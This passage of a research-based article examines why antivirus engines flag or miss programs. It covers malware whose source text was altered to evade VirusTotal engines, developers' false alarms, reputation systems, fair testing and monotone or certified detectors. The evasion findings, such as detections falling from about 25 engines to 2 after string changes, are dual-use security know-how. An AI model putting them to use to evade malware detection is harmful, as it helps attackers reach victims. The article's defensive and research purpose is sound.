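A later experiment suggests that many antivirus engines depend on text, at least for one kind of malware. In *MalFusion* (2024), Sri Shaila G and Faloutsos changed text in the source code of malware for routers and other small connected devices, without affecting what the programs did. The main set had 280 files, built from seven malicious programs for ARM and MIPS processors with several compilers and settings. They submitted the files to VirusTotal, which ran 71 engines, and counted a file as detected if at least eight engines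 flagged it.

The paper's introduction gives an average drop from 22 engines to about 2. The detailed results are slightly higher. The results for ARM files appear below, and those for MIPS files are nearly the same.

| Files | Average number of engines that flagged them |
|---|---|
| Original malware | 25.4 |
| Malware with changed text | 2.5 |
| The same changed files two weeks later | 20.5 |
| Harmless sorting program | 0 |
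| Sorting program with text from malware | 22.9 |
| The same altered sorting programs a year later | 35.9 |

None of the changed malware reached eight detections at first, but almost all of it did two weeks later. A second set of 240 files, from six other programs, showed a similar initial fall in detections. The changed malware also contained a little extra code, so the text may not explain the whole fall. The harmless, 41-line sorting program is better evidence of the text's effect, because text copied from malware was enough to make about 23 engines flag it.

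Changing the instructions but not the text had much less effect. When the researchers built some of the original malware with a compiler that disguises the program's code, an average of at least 25 engines still flagged it. The compiler mattered more once the text had changed. Two weeks after submission, the best engines caught 57% of the ARM files with changed text and disguised code, compared with over 90% of the changed ARM files from the other compilers.

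Detection rates for individual products could move in opposite directions, which an average over 71 engines does not show. Kaspersky's engine flagged 99.3% of the original ARM files and none of the files with changed text. Symantec's flagged 29.3% of the originals and 61.4% of the changed files.

The engines recovered within two weeks partly by using new shortcuts. When Sri Shaila G and Faloutsos put the changed text into the sorting program, an average of 6.9 engines flagged the ARM versions, and a year later 22.3 did. Fortinet's engine flagged harmless programs that contained an altered piece of text but not those with the original, although the researchers had chosen the alteration arbitrarily. Some engines had evidently come to treat the invented text as a sign of malware.

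The engines' agreement may exaggerate how many vendors reached this conclusion independently. Vendors often tell the testing organisation AV-Comparatives that a file must be malware because other products on a multi-scanning service flag it. AV-Comparatives calls this "copycat behaviour we increasingly observe" in its *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025). A false alarm copied in this way can spread for a year without any vendor examining the file again.

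These results concern antivirus products in general more than learned detectors. Some engines flagged a program of about ten lines that only displayed a few pieces of text from malware, as a hand-written rule would. Sri Shaila G and Faloutsos describe the engines as learning, but a vendor could also have added new signatures within two weeks. The 280 files come from only seven programs whose source code was public, so vendors could easily have written rules based on their text. Windows malware with unpublished source code might give different results.

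### Small edits, program length and icons

Developers' reports about Windows programs cover a wider range of changes but are much less controlled. In *Visual Studio 2015 + Heur.AdvML.B*, two developers found that Norton sometimes stopped flagging a nearly empty program after they added a line or two of code. In *False Heur.AdvML.B detections with Visual Studio*, a developer called Claude rebuilt an application step by step and found that Norton accepted it after he or she removed one line that set up a random number generator. Claude repeated the test many times. The alarm stopped after code was added in the first case and removed in the second, so length alone cannot explain both.

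A small edit also changes other parts of the compiled file, so these developers had not isolated the edited line as the cause. In another report from the 2016 thread, Symantec stopped flagging a program after its developer rewrote a line that contained a local network address. An address is more closely related to a program's behaviour than a feature such as file size. Malware often contains the addresses of its operators' servers, so a detector might reasonably give weight to an address in the code, even though this one was harmless.

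The most explicit claim about length comes from a forum for assembly-language programmers. A member called Calanor had written a small program that patched and started a commercial product, and customers complained that their antivirus software flagged it. Calanor added roughly 50 KB of useless instructions, and the software stopped flagging it. The post doesn't include the antivirus product, the date or the detection name. The added instructions changed the file's entropy and mix of bytes as well as its size, and a program that modifies another program is already suspicious. The report is consistent with a detector that is more likely to flag very small programs, but also with several other explanations.

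Calanor was replying to a better-documented case, *My simple compiler generates an EXE identified as trojan* (FlierMate, 2021). FlierMate had written a hobby compiler that understood only two commands, one to display a line of text and one to wait for input. It built every program from the same template, so its outputs differed only in their text and the number and order of the commands. Defender flagged some of them and accepted others. After FlierMate reported one file, Microsoft removed the detection. The next day, Defender made the same detection in another output, which only displayed "Hello World!".

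One would expect near-identical harmless files to get different verdicts if many files lay close to a detector's threshold, but also if the product used rules that match particular files. FlierMate wrote an equivalent program with an ordinary assembler and found that Defender flagged it after two header changes that didn't affect what the program did. But those changes also made the file almost identical to the one Defender had already flagged, so Defender may have recognised a near copy. Another forum member pointed out that the first file's name, Test.txt.EXE, used a trick common in malware, in which Windows hides the ".EXE" and the program looks like a text file. FlierMate did not test the name separately.

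In October 2024, Dave Turnbull tried to test whether a program's icon, a clear example of a surface feature, affects Norton's verdict. In a reply to ARV's question about Norton, Turnbull described using a free editing tool to give one of two identical programs a new icon. Norton quarantined that one and left the other alone. But when Turnbull compared the files, they differed far more than a new icon could explain. The editing tool had apparently rearranged much of the file, and the test cannot rule out that it also added something unwanted. Norton later altered the flagged file and then accepted it with the new icon still in place, which is evidence against the icon as the cause.

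### Rebuilds, installers and reputation

Several developers report that an antivirus product flagged a new version of their program after the vendor had cleared the previous one. Cyotek's *CrowdStrike Falcon False Positives* describes months of this with two website tools. CrowdStrike's support staff would confirm that a build was clean and add it to a list of accepted files, but the product would flag the next build as soon as it appeared. A developer in the 2016 Norton thread had the same experience after an update. An exception for a single file doesn't change the detector, so a new build gets a similar score to the old one but isn't covered by the exception. In these cases, the score may hardly have changed between versions.

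Customising an installer can also stop antivirus products from recognising it. In the undated support thread *Windows Defender false positive on 7.6.2.0 Host MSI*, Defender deleted a customised installer for Remote Utilities, a program for controlling other computers remotely. The software's maker replied that every custom package has a different file hash, a short code calculated from the file's entire contents, so a product may flag it even when it accepts the standard package. Exceptions and reputation systems use the hash to recognise known files, but it would be useless to a learned detector because any edit changes it completely. The alarm had an "!ml" name, so a learned detector probably gave the file a high score, and the standard package may have passed only because Defender already recognised it. The customised settings could also have raised the score, and attackers use remote-control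 software too.

McAfee's product seems to be even stricter with new files. In September 2025 it quarantined a program that its developer had just compiled. The product's log gave the program the lowest reputation, as an unsigned file with no previous record, and a very high probability of being malicious. Trident, in *McAfee Uses Default-Deny on Executables*, concludes that McAfee blocks unknown programs by default. One program is too little to establish such a policy, but the log shows why a developer who edits a program and sees a new verdict should not assume that the edit caused it, since rebuilding the file may have been enough.

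Reputation was almost certainly the main cause in a case from Durham University. Roderick MacKenzie had distributed a scientific simulation program as an unsigned file for more than a decade, with few problems. MacKenzie recounts in *What happens when Microsoft Defender flags your software* that the trouble began with a new version carrying a self-made digital signature, which no recognised authority had confirmed. Within minutes, Microsoft's software was blocking the download as a virus. It then blocked everything else MacKenzie uploaded, including old releases it had accepted for years.

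The files of the old releases had not changed, so their contents cannot explain the new verdicts. MacKenzie thinks Microsoft's systems had begun to treat the website as suspicious because it had suddenly started offering unfamiliar signed files and replacing them every few minutes. The systems accepted one widely used older version again after about an hour. MacKenzie then left the site unchanged for more than six weeks before uploading a new unsigned version without trouble. This explanation is MacKenzie's own reconstruction, but the blocking of unchanged files supports it well.

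Vendors do correct such mistakes, usually without giving a reason. In October 2025, bffan44 (2025), the developer of an app for gamers, reported in *My companies app incorrectly detected as a trojan* that a Microsoft analyst had confirmed that the app was safe and that the company had resolved an "!ml" detection. The exchange shows that the verdict was wrong, but not which features produced it.

In a June 2026 case, four vendors on VirusTotal, including Microsoft, flagged a developer's small animation program, which had music and a custom icon. In *Why is my new executable being flagged...* (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's question site gave three likely reasons: the file had no signature and so no reputation, it opened a music file in the user's Downloads folder without asking, and the icon could have altered its entropy. The moderator worked for an outside company and reported no analysis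 of the compiled file. The second reason concerns the program's behavior rather than a surface feature. The third is a guess, because the developer had not scanned a version without the icon.

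## Why a proprietary verdict is hard to explain

The developers in these cases had little more than a verdict and a detection name. Botacin, Domingues and colleagues point out in *AntiViruses under the Microscope* that outsiders have seen the source code of commercial products mostly through leaks by attackers, which are too old to describe current products. Researchers therefore lack basic facts, such as when a company relies on signatures and how many it adds.

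Several hidden parts of a product can affect a verdict:

| Hidden from the developer | How it can affect the verdict |
|---|---|
| Features and weights | An edit may change many features, and only the vendor can find out which ones count |
| Score and threshold | A file may have passed narrowly or easily, and the vendor may move the threshold |
| Model version | Retraining can change the score of an unchanged file |
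| Reputation data | New information about a publisher, website or related program can override the score |
| Deciding layer | The decision may come from a signature, a hand-written rule, a learned detector or a server |

The layer that produces the verdict can depend on how the scan starts. According to Botacin and colleagues, a product might use signatures when a user scans a file, and a learned model of the program's system calls when the program runs. It might also send suspicious files to a server later. A developer who scans the old version by hand but runs the new one may therefore be comparing verdicts from two different detectors.

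Some warnings that look like antivirus alarms come from elsewhere. SmartScreen, a Windows feature that warns about unfamiliar downloads, is separate from Defender Antivirus, according to Microsoft's *Software developer FAQ*. Eric Lawrence, who works on Defender but blogs in a personal capacity, explains in *Security Software False Positives* (text/plain, January 2026) that SmartScreen may stop a program merely because it is uncommon. A company can also ban a program from its own computers, he writes. Defender's antivirus engine then enforces the ban and shows a name in the same format as a malware name, although nobody has judged the program malicious.

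### What a detection name reveals

A Microsoft detection name such as Trojan:Win32/Wacatac.C!ml has five parts: the type of malware ("Trojan"), the platform ("Win32"), the family ("Wacatac"), the variant ("C") and a suffix ("!ml"). Microsoft describes a family as a group of malware with common characteristics, and says its analysts determine each part of the name when they research a threat. A developer whose program receives this name could easily conclude that an analyst had studied the program and recognised it as Wacatac.

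A reply in the Microsoft forum thread *Question behavior same malware* explains that a detection name ending in "!ml" typically does not refer to a fully analysed family, and that two files with the same name can behave differently. Microsoft's own naming guide describes any suffix after an exclamation mark only as an internal indicator.

Malwarebytes labels some files Malware.AI followed by a number, usually about nine digits long. According to *Malware.AI*, published by the company's business division, ThreatDown, these labels come from a system that learns without human involvement. The label identifies the part of the product that flagged the file, but not the features, score or threshold it used.

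Even the vendor may not have a short explanation for a verdict. Microsoft says one reason to use machine learning is that a piece of malware may have hundreds of thousands of attributes, far more than a person could review. A full list of those attributes and their weights would be accurate but would not tell a developer what to correct.

### Other explanations for a changed verdict

Suppose a developer makes a program longer and the detector stops flagging it. The added length could have changed the verdict, but so could rebuilding the file, its new hash or the later time of the scan.

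Editing an Android app invalidates its digital signature and changes its hash, so if an antivirus product stops detecting a malicious app after its code is disguised, the disguise might not be the reason. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to earlier research that attributed lost detections to the disguise.

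To measure this effect, Meng and colleagues removed the signatures from 22,502 apps and submitted the unsigned apps to VirusTotal. They also re-signed the apps with either a publicly available key or a new key of their own. They did not edit the code, but taking the apps apart and reassembling them may have changed other details.

| Version of the app | Malicious verdicts lost at the first scan | Malicious verdicts lost at a later scan |
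|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | 31.4% | 15.4% |
| Signed with a public key | 25.4% | 12.8% |
| Signed with a new key | 24.2% | 23.3% |

A researcher who had also changed the code could have wrongly attributed all of these losses to that change. The losses also depended on the time of the scan, since two of the three rates fell by about half at the later scan.

Measuring the effect of packing requires a control that is rebuilt and re-signed but not packed. Alibaba's engine lost 99.9% of its detections after packing, but it had already lost 97.7% after re-signing alone. F-Prot's engine lost 89.7% after packing and only 2.1% after re-signing alone. Packing therefore explains most of the change for F-Prot but very little of it for Alibaba. Without the control, both engines would seem very sensitive to packing. The percentages apply to Android apps, which must carry a signature, and may be quite different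 for Windows programs, but tests on either need a control.

Reputation is another possible cause. MacKenzie, whose simulation program Microsoft's software had blocked, says SmartScreen tracks reputation by file hash, so a rebuilt file starts with none. Microsoft also considers what a program installs, what arrives with it and what else is on the same machines.

The engine may also have changed between the two scans. *Maat* (2020) reports that only 15% of the Android apps in one collection kept exactly the same VirusTotal verdicts between 12 and 26 April 2019, and nearly a quarter had at least three changes. These figures combine the verdicts of many engines, so any given engine would change its verdict much less often. Many changes are brief, and Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning a file on three consecutive days to identify them.

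Language models can vary in their verdicts even without an update. In Choi's repeated tests, the share of files that got exactly the same verdict in all ten runs ranged from 36.7% to 93.1%.

Earlier uploads can also affect later verdicts. In an experiment by Sri Shaila G and Faloutsos, VirusTotal's engines learned to flag altered malware within two weeks, and a harmless program might cause a similar reaction. MacKenzie's account, published by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, describes a possible example. After the first block, MacKenzie uploaded more files to try to reverse the problem, but this "only made matters worse". Someone trying to evade detection might also replace files in quick succession.

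If MacKenzie's reconstruction is right, each attempted repair made the next verdict less informative, because the system became more likely to flag later versions whatever they contained. The new build that Microsoft's software finally accepted was unsigned and followed a long pause. MacKenzie also redesigned the program's start-up, and if the accepted build included that change, there are at least three possible reasons it passed.

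### A fair test for a harmless program

A developer can rule out some of these explanations by testing a harmless program of their own. If they suspect that code length, the icon or the debug setting causes an alarm, they need five files: the untouched original, a control rebuilt from the same source code, and three versions that each differ from the control in one of these respects.

On each of five days, the developer scans the original file twice and scans two new builds of every other version. The developer runs each day's scans within an hour, in random order, with the same product and settings, and records the file's hash, the time, the detection name and the version of the product's definitions for each scan. Microsoft's form for reporting mistakes, *Submit a file for malware analysis*, also has fields for the detection name and definition version.

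The results below are invented:

| Version | Scans | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original file, unchanged | 10 | 0 |
| Rebuilt control | 10 | 4 |
| Longer code | 10 | 5 |
| New icon | 10 | 4 |
| Debug setting | 10 | 10 |

The original program raised no alarms, the longer version raised five, and a control rebuilt from unchanged source raised four. The test therefore gives no good evidence that length or the icon matters, though length would have looked important without the control. Most of the difference from the original probably comes from something all new builds share, such as their lack of reputation.

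The debug setting produced more alarms than even the rebuilt control, ten compared with four. If the setting made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about 1.1% of such tests, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. The true figure is probably higher because the method assumes independent results, but builds scanned on the same day go through the same engine, and nearly identical files tend to get the same verdict.

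More comparisons also make a false finding more likely. The developer compared three changed versions with the control. Testing the same versions with five products would make 15 comparisons. If each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference that is not real, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is about 54%. A common correction divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. The debug result would meet the limit of 1.7% for three comparisons but not the limit of 0.33% for 15. A developer who reports only the most striking result, or keeps trying versions until one passes, hides this problem.

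It is also hard to change just one attribute. Adding code can move addresses throughout a program, and the tool that Dave Turnbull used to replace an icon apparently rearranged much of the file. The developer should therefore compare the finished files as well as the source code. The developer can also test the effect of length by adding two different pieces of code of the same size, one at a time. If only one of them changes the verdict, length alone cannot be the reason.

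Zhu and colleagues scanned files with desktop products offline on a fresh virtual machine, which keeps earlier scans from influencing later ones. But scanning offline also leaves out the vendor's servers and much of the reputation data, so the results may not match what customers experience. A developer who wants both isolated and realistic results has to run separate tests with and without a connection.

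Even a careful test shows only that a change to the file affected one product's verdicts during one week. It can't show which layer produced the verdict, or whether the debug setting matters by itself or through the extra code it adds. The result may not hold for another program or for the next version of the model. Even if no verdict changes, the product may still use the attribute, because the score may have moved without crossing the threshold.

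### Imitating a detector from its verdicts

A developer can submit many files to a product, record its verdicts and train another model to reproduce them, then examine that model freely. The main difficulty is that different rules can give the same verdicts on all the submitted files. Suppose every small program in the collection is unsigned, every large one is signed, and the product flags only the small ones. One imitation may learn to flag small files and another to flag unsigned ones. Both match the product on every submitted file, but they disagree about a small signed program, and the developer cannot tell from the recorded verdicts which verdict the product would give.

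Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) measured this problem on other kinds of data in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*. In one experiment, they trained a neural network to predict from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained an imitation on the network's answers and made thousands of slightly different versions of the imitation by randomly switching off a small part of it. Even when they switched off no more than 3%, so that the versions still agreed closely with the original network, they could find a version whose predictions differed from the imitation's for 8 to 10% of people.

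In the paper's census experiments, between 20% and 100% of people received conflicting predictions. That range includes anyone for whom even one of 5,000 versions disagreed, so the 8 to 10% figure is a better guide to how far two good imitations can differ. Even that figure is the largest difference found rather than a typical one.

*Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 antivirus products and concluded that a model that imitates a product can match its verdicts yet miss the bytes that decide them, although querying the product many times can locate some of those bytes.

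### Why explanations vary between runs

Attribution methods try to explain a single verdict by estimating how much each feature contributed. LIME, a widely used one, makes many altered copies of the input and records the detector's output for each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The model's coefficients serve as the explanation.

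LIME works much better with scores than with verdicts. Suppose a file scores 0.99 and the threshold is 0.90. One alteration lowers the score to 0.91 and another leaves it at 0.99. With the scores, LIME can identify the first alteration as important, but someone who sees only verdicts gets "malicious" both times. If every altered copy gets the same verdict, LIME cannot identify which alterations matter. Submitting thousands of copies to find the few whose verdicts change could also affect the vendor's later verdicts.

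LIME's explanation can vary from run to run because it chooses the alterations at random. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) measured the agreement between repeated runs on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME scored 0.136. Anchor, which looks for a short rule that is enough to produce the verdict, scored 0.160. Both scores are too low for a developer to rely on a single run.

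Other methods and settings are more stable. SHAP estimates a feature's contribution by averaging its effect over different combinations of features. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) found that SHAP's weights for one image varied by only about 1% on average across 100 runs.

Explanations can also change when the detector changes slightly, as it might after an update. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020) tested this with Android malware detectors. The stability of LIME's explanations was about 0.85 on one dataset, while the stability of LEMNA's averaged below 0.4. A third method, LORE, gave quite different explanations for two detectors that differed only in their number of trees, 99 and 100.

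Mohammed and Zhang ran TRUSTEE several times on each mix of files, partly to see how much its explanations varied. Agreement between runs is necessary for a trustworthy explanation but not enough, because a method can give the same wrong explanation every time.

### The dispute over disclosure

Vendors have reasonable grounds for keeping their detection methods secret. An attacker who knows which features matter can concentrate on changing those, and competitors could copy rules that took experts years to develop. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Signature Knowledge Shielding* that attackers can gradually learn even a secret set of signatures by repeatedly changing a file and checking whether the product's verdict changes.

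One proposal is to add extra signatures that change the verdict irregularly, which makes it harder to work out what triggered the original detection. In a prototype built on the open-source scanner ClamAV, one leading method for finding the trigger then needed up to 283 times as many queries on average, while scanning time increased only slightly. The extra signatures can add alarms but never remove one.

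The extra signatures raised the false positive rate by 0.0891 percentage points in the test, or about 891 more false alarms per million harmless files. That increase alone is most of the 0.1% that Nguyen and colleagues consider the highest acceptable rate for a product, and 89 times the 0.001% they prefer. The same irregular changes would also confuse a developer running an honest test, because a small edit could add or remove an alarm for reasons unrelated to the rule that Yang and colleagues want to protect.

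The argument for disclosure is that developers can lose users through a mistake they cannot examine. Some licences also restrict independent comparisons. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) calls the four commercial products it tested AV1 to AV4 because their licences barred the researchers from naming them in a comparative publication. Such terms make it harder for the public to learn which products make a particular mistake.

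Secrecy may also protect less than vendors hope. In tests by Šrndić and Laskov on PDFRATE and by Herzog and colleagues on Android detectors, extra knowledge of the detector gave attackers only a modest advantage. But these experiments let attackers try many changes, and secrecy may protect more when a vendor can limit the number of queries.

A vendor can explain part of a verdict without disclosing the whole model. Arctic Wolf's *Threat indicators* describes suspicious traits that the company's product finds in files. One indicator means that a program imports functions for reading command-line arguments. Many harmless programs do this too, so a developer can learn from the description what the product found but not how much it affected the verdict. A vendor could also tell the developer whether the verdict came from a signature, a learned detector or reputation. This would help the developer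 direct a complaint and would reveal much less to an attacker than a list of weights.

### Reporting a false alarm

Developers can ask a vendor to correct a verdict but usually not to explain it. Lawrence's January 2026 post attributes many false alarms to detection rules so broad that they also catch harmless files. The vendor has to narrow the rule, and usually distributes the correction in an automatic update. In its advice to developers, Microsoft admits to a cause more relevant to learned detectors, which is that some of its "more aggressive classifiers" occasionally misjudge normal files.

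A developer can contest a Defender detection by signing in to Microsoft's portal and submitting the file. Automated systems scan it immediately, and an analyst may then review it. The status changes from "Submitted" to "In progress" when the analyst begins and to "Closed" after a final determination. A developer who disagrees can use the contact form provided with the result.

Microsoft's analysts give priority to files that could affect many computers and to enterprise customers, so an independent developer with few users may have to wait longer. Kevin-2125 (2025) complained on 31 December 2025, in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Malware Submissions All "In Progress"...*, that several files had been pending for two weeks. Those files were suspected malware rather than disputed false alarms, and the wait fell over the holidays, so the complaint is weak evidence of normal waiting times.

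Developers cannot avoid the process by having a program approved in advance, because Microsoft does not accept files for that purpose. It recommends signing every release consistently with a certificate from a recognised authority, which helps its analysts connect a new file with what they already know about the publisher. They may then quickly add the program to a list of known files. Much less often, they add the certificate to a list of trusted publishers. MacKenzie had avoided buying a certificate for years because it would have cost more each year than the project's entire hosting budget.

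## Making detectors depend less on surface features

Developers can only work around a detector's reliance on surface features, but vendors and researchers can try to reduce it by changing the training data, the model or the way they correct mistakes after release.

### Cleaner training data

The most direct remedy is to balance the training data so that a surface feature doesn't help distinguish malicious files from harmless ones. If most 32-bit programs in a collection are malicious, a researcher can select equal numbers of malicious and harmless 32-bit programs, and do the same for 64-bit programs. Processor type alone then doesn't predict a file's label, so training should give it little weight.

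Matching discards a lot of data. In Choi's collection, only 11.7% of the 32-bit Windows programs were harmless, so keeping these and an equal number of malicious ones would leave about 23% of the 32-bit files. Among the 64-bit programs, 14.3% were malicious, and about 29% would remain. Matching on size and packing too would leave even fewer. Researchers can instead keep every file and give more weight to the rarer combinations of label, size and packing, but a few unusual programs then have a large influence on the model.

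Matching helps only with the attributes that someone thought to match. Experiments by Basciano and colleagues and by Mohammed and Zhang suggest that a detector can come to rely on other surface features once the known shortcuts are gone.

Near-copies cause a different problem. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 malicious files are builds of one trojan, all about 61 KB long. A decision tree that splits near that size classifies all 2,000 correctly, although the evidence comes from a single program. If a random fifth of the collection becomes the test set, it will contain about 400 of the builds, and recognising them by their size will raise the detector's score. Keeping all the builds in either the training set or the test set, as Basciano and colleagues did with files from the same software component, makes the test fairer. To stop the builds from dominating the training as well, the researcher has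 to remove most of them or give each less weight. The researcher also has to decide how similar two files must be to count as copies, and a rule that counts too many files as copies may discard real variety.

Splitting the files by date can reveal shortcuts that stop working, though it does not remove them. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) used 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. They trained detectors on scans from before a chosen date, using only the labels known by then, and tested them on later scans. An ordinary detector trained on data up to March 2013 caught 68% of the malware in the next scans, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. On scans from February 2014 it caught 58%, with a false positive rate of 9.6%, a decline that a random split would have hidden.

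A date split needs reliable dates. The creation time in a file's header is unreliable because whoever builds the file can set it to anything. The Android dataset Hypercube, which Herzog and colleagues used, dates each app by its upload to Google Play. All its apps come from that one store, so a detector cannot use an app's source to guess its label. Herzog and colleagues consider it the least biased public dataset for Android malware that they know of. In the test period, 85% of the distinct strings never occurred in the training year, which shows how quickly software changes.

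### Detectors that ignore harmless evidence

Better data can make a shortcut less attractive, but it cannot guarantee that added content will leave a malicious verdict in place. A monotone detector can. Its score never falls when a feature value rises:

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Here x lists the features of the original file, x′ lists those of the altered file, and f is the score. If the original scores at or above the threshold and adding content can only raise feature values, the altered file scores at least as high and is still classified as malicious. This holds no matter how much someone adds or how well they know the model.

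In a linear model, monotonicity means that no weight can be negative. The version resource in the earlier example would have a weight of zero instead of −0.3, so the sum would stay at 2.4 and the verdict would not flip. In boosted trees, the training program limits the leaf values so that the branch for higher feature values never gives a lower output.

The guarantee also depends on how the features respond to additions. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that byte histograms are unsuitable because adding some bytes lowers the share of all the others. A monotone model that used EMBER's byte shares could therefore give a lower score to a longer file. Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any detector that withstands a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably transformed features.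 For example, if malware can swap one Windows function for an equivalent one, a single count covering both stays the same after the swap.

Incer and colleagues kept eight of the 13 groups of features from an earlier detector. They dropped section entropies, resource lists and other header details because malware authors can easily change these in either direction. They reversed the digital signature feature to record the absence of a signature from a trusted publisher, so removing a signature can only raise the score. They also replaced the separate features for each packer with a single feature that records whether a program is packed.

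Averaged over five test dates, Incer and colleagues' monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector that used all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. The researchers call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It ranged from 8 to 20 points across the dates. The two detectors differed in both features and model type, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from monotonicity.

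Running the monotone detector alongside an ordinary one, and treating a file as malicious if either flags it, removes most of the loss. In one combination, the monotone detector caught 56% of the malware and the ordinary one raised the total to 73%, with about 1% of harmless files flagged. Added content could not have hidden the 56%, though it might have hidden the remaining 17% that only the ordinary detector caught.

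A monotone detector can still rely heavily on surface features. Incer and colleagues' trees used poor reputation and packing more often than any other features. Packing a legitimate program can only raise its score, and nothing else in the file can offset the increase. Monotonicity stops added content from turning a malicious verdict benign, but it doesn't prevent false alarms.

The constraint does not always protect neural networks. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed networks without negative weights as a defence against added harmless content. According to *Mal2GCN* (2021), later studies found that a version of MalConv restricted in this way was still vulnerable to added data. The *Mal2GCN* detector uses one network to analyse the calls between a program's functions and another to classify the result. It was fully robust to added harmless code only when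 both networks were restricted. Similarly, when Herzog and colleagues restricted only the last layer of an Android detector, an attack that used full knowledge of the model could still hide all the malware the detector had caught.

The idea also works for detectors that watch a program run. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) built networks in which each new line of a program's activity log can raise the probability of malware but never lower it. Once such a detector has flagged a program, harmless-looking activity cannot reverse the verdict.

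### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft added monotone models to Defender's cloud service in late 2018, after the work by Incer and colleagues. Around mid-2019, the company reported using three of them. They caught less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Microsoft ran both kinds and combined their results. Each month, one monotone model blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices where nothing else had stopped it.

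Microsoft's main example is LockerGoga, ransomware signed with a certificate from a recognised authority. The monotone models ignore certificates, so the signature could not lower the scores they gave it. Microsoft also presents these models as a defence against attacks like the one that misled Cylance's product by adding text from a game to malware.

The account gives no false positive rate, so the harm to honest developers is unknown. It also doesn't show that Defender's final verdict is monotone. Microsoft feeds its models' results into another model, where an ordinary model's low score might outweigh a monotone model's high one. Incer and colleagues avoid this problem by flagging a file if either detector flags it.

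### MalSets

In November 2026, Herzog and colleagues introduced MalSets, a monotone detector designed to lose less accuracy. It builds on the design described earlier that keeps only the strongest signals in an Android app. A general text encoder from OpenAI converts each string in the app into a list of numbers, and a small network turns this list into 200 signals. For each signal, MalSets keeps the highest value that any string produces, then adds up the results:

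s = b + Σ wⱼ × mⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

Here mⱼ is the highest value of signal j, wⱼ is its weight and b is a starting value. Suppose there are two signals, with weights 2 and 1, and b is 0. An app with m₁ = 0.9 and m₂ = 0.2 scores 2.0. If someone adds a harmless string with values 0.1 and 0.5, m₁ stays at 0.9, m₂ rises to 0.5 and the score rises to 2.3. The small network can have negative weights because each string passes through it separately and cannot change another string's signals.

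The test used 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. An app counted as malicious if at least two products on VirusTotal flagged it. The detectors trained on apps from 2021 and then received 400 newly labelled apps a month. The table gives F1 scores for the last 30 months, which combine precision with the share of malware caught. It also gives the results of the strongest search for harmless code to add.

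| Detector | F1 on unaltered apps | Caught malware that additions could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 37.5% | 100% |
| The same network without negative weights | 13.1% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 0% |
| Strongest signals, unrestricted final stage | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |

MalSets did far better than the other monotone detectors and slightly better than ordinary boosted trees. But monotonicity lowered its F1 by 9.7 points, or a fifth, compared with the same design with an unrestricted final stage. The zeros in the last column cover only malware that a detector had caught before the additions.

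Whether MalSets is better than the unrestricted version depends on how often attackers add harmless content. Herzog and colleagues also altered all the malware from January 2022 onwards and retrained the detectors on the altered apps. MalSets stayed at 38.4%. The unrestricted version learned from them and scored 36.7% in one variant of the test and 30.3% in another. MalSets was therefore ahead by 1.7 to 8.1 points when attackers altered every malicious app, but behind by 9.7 points when they altered none.

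Reading every string seems to account for part of the improvement over older monotone detectors. A monotone detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any harmless app that has all the same features and more. Herzog and colleagues report this conflict for 32% of the malware with a fixed list of 10,000 strings, 14% with a list of 100,000, and 3% with every string. But the 100,000-string list gave almost the same F1 as reading every string, so other limits must also matter.

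The guarantee covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues left out attacks that remove or disguise suspicious strings. They also tested only Android apps, whose features in this dataset are all strings. A Windows detector built on this design would need a safe way to use header values, byte counts and file size, or have to do without them.

### Training with altered copies and certifying the result

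Researchers can also train a detector on altered files so that it tolerates changes. In 2019, David Elkind of CrowdStrike paired each EMBER training file with a copy that had random text added, and trained a neural network with a penalty for processing the two differently. The network caught more altered malware than an ordinary one at every penalty level tested, but too large a penalty made it worse at its main task. The method does not guarantee that a detector will catch altered malware, and Elkind stressed that the results did not apply to CrowdStrike's products, which use different data and features.

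Smoothing adds a majority vote to this kind of training. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (April 2026), Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues divided EMBER's measurements into groups of about 50. They made 15 altered versions of each malicious training file by setting a random fifth of the groups to zero and adding random noise to a tenth of the remaining values. To judge a new file, the detector makes 50 versions in the same way, classifies each one and takes the majority verdict.

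The size of the majority determines the certificate, a statement of how far the measurements can move without changing the verdict:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the majority's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a distance on the normal curve. In the paper's example, 90 of 100 votes give a p of about 0.78. With σ at 0.3, R is about 0.23. The verdict should stay the same if the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the measurements is less than R.

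The certified distance, R, covers very few real edits. Even 50 unanimous votes would give an R of only about 0.3 at that noise level. EMBER records file size in bytes, and Giri and colleagues mention no rescaling. If the measurements keep their original units, adding one byte to a file moves its measurements by at least 1, more than three times the certified distance.

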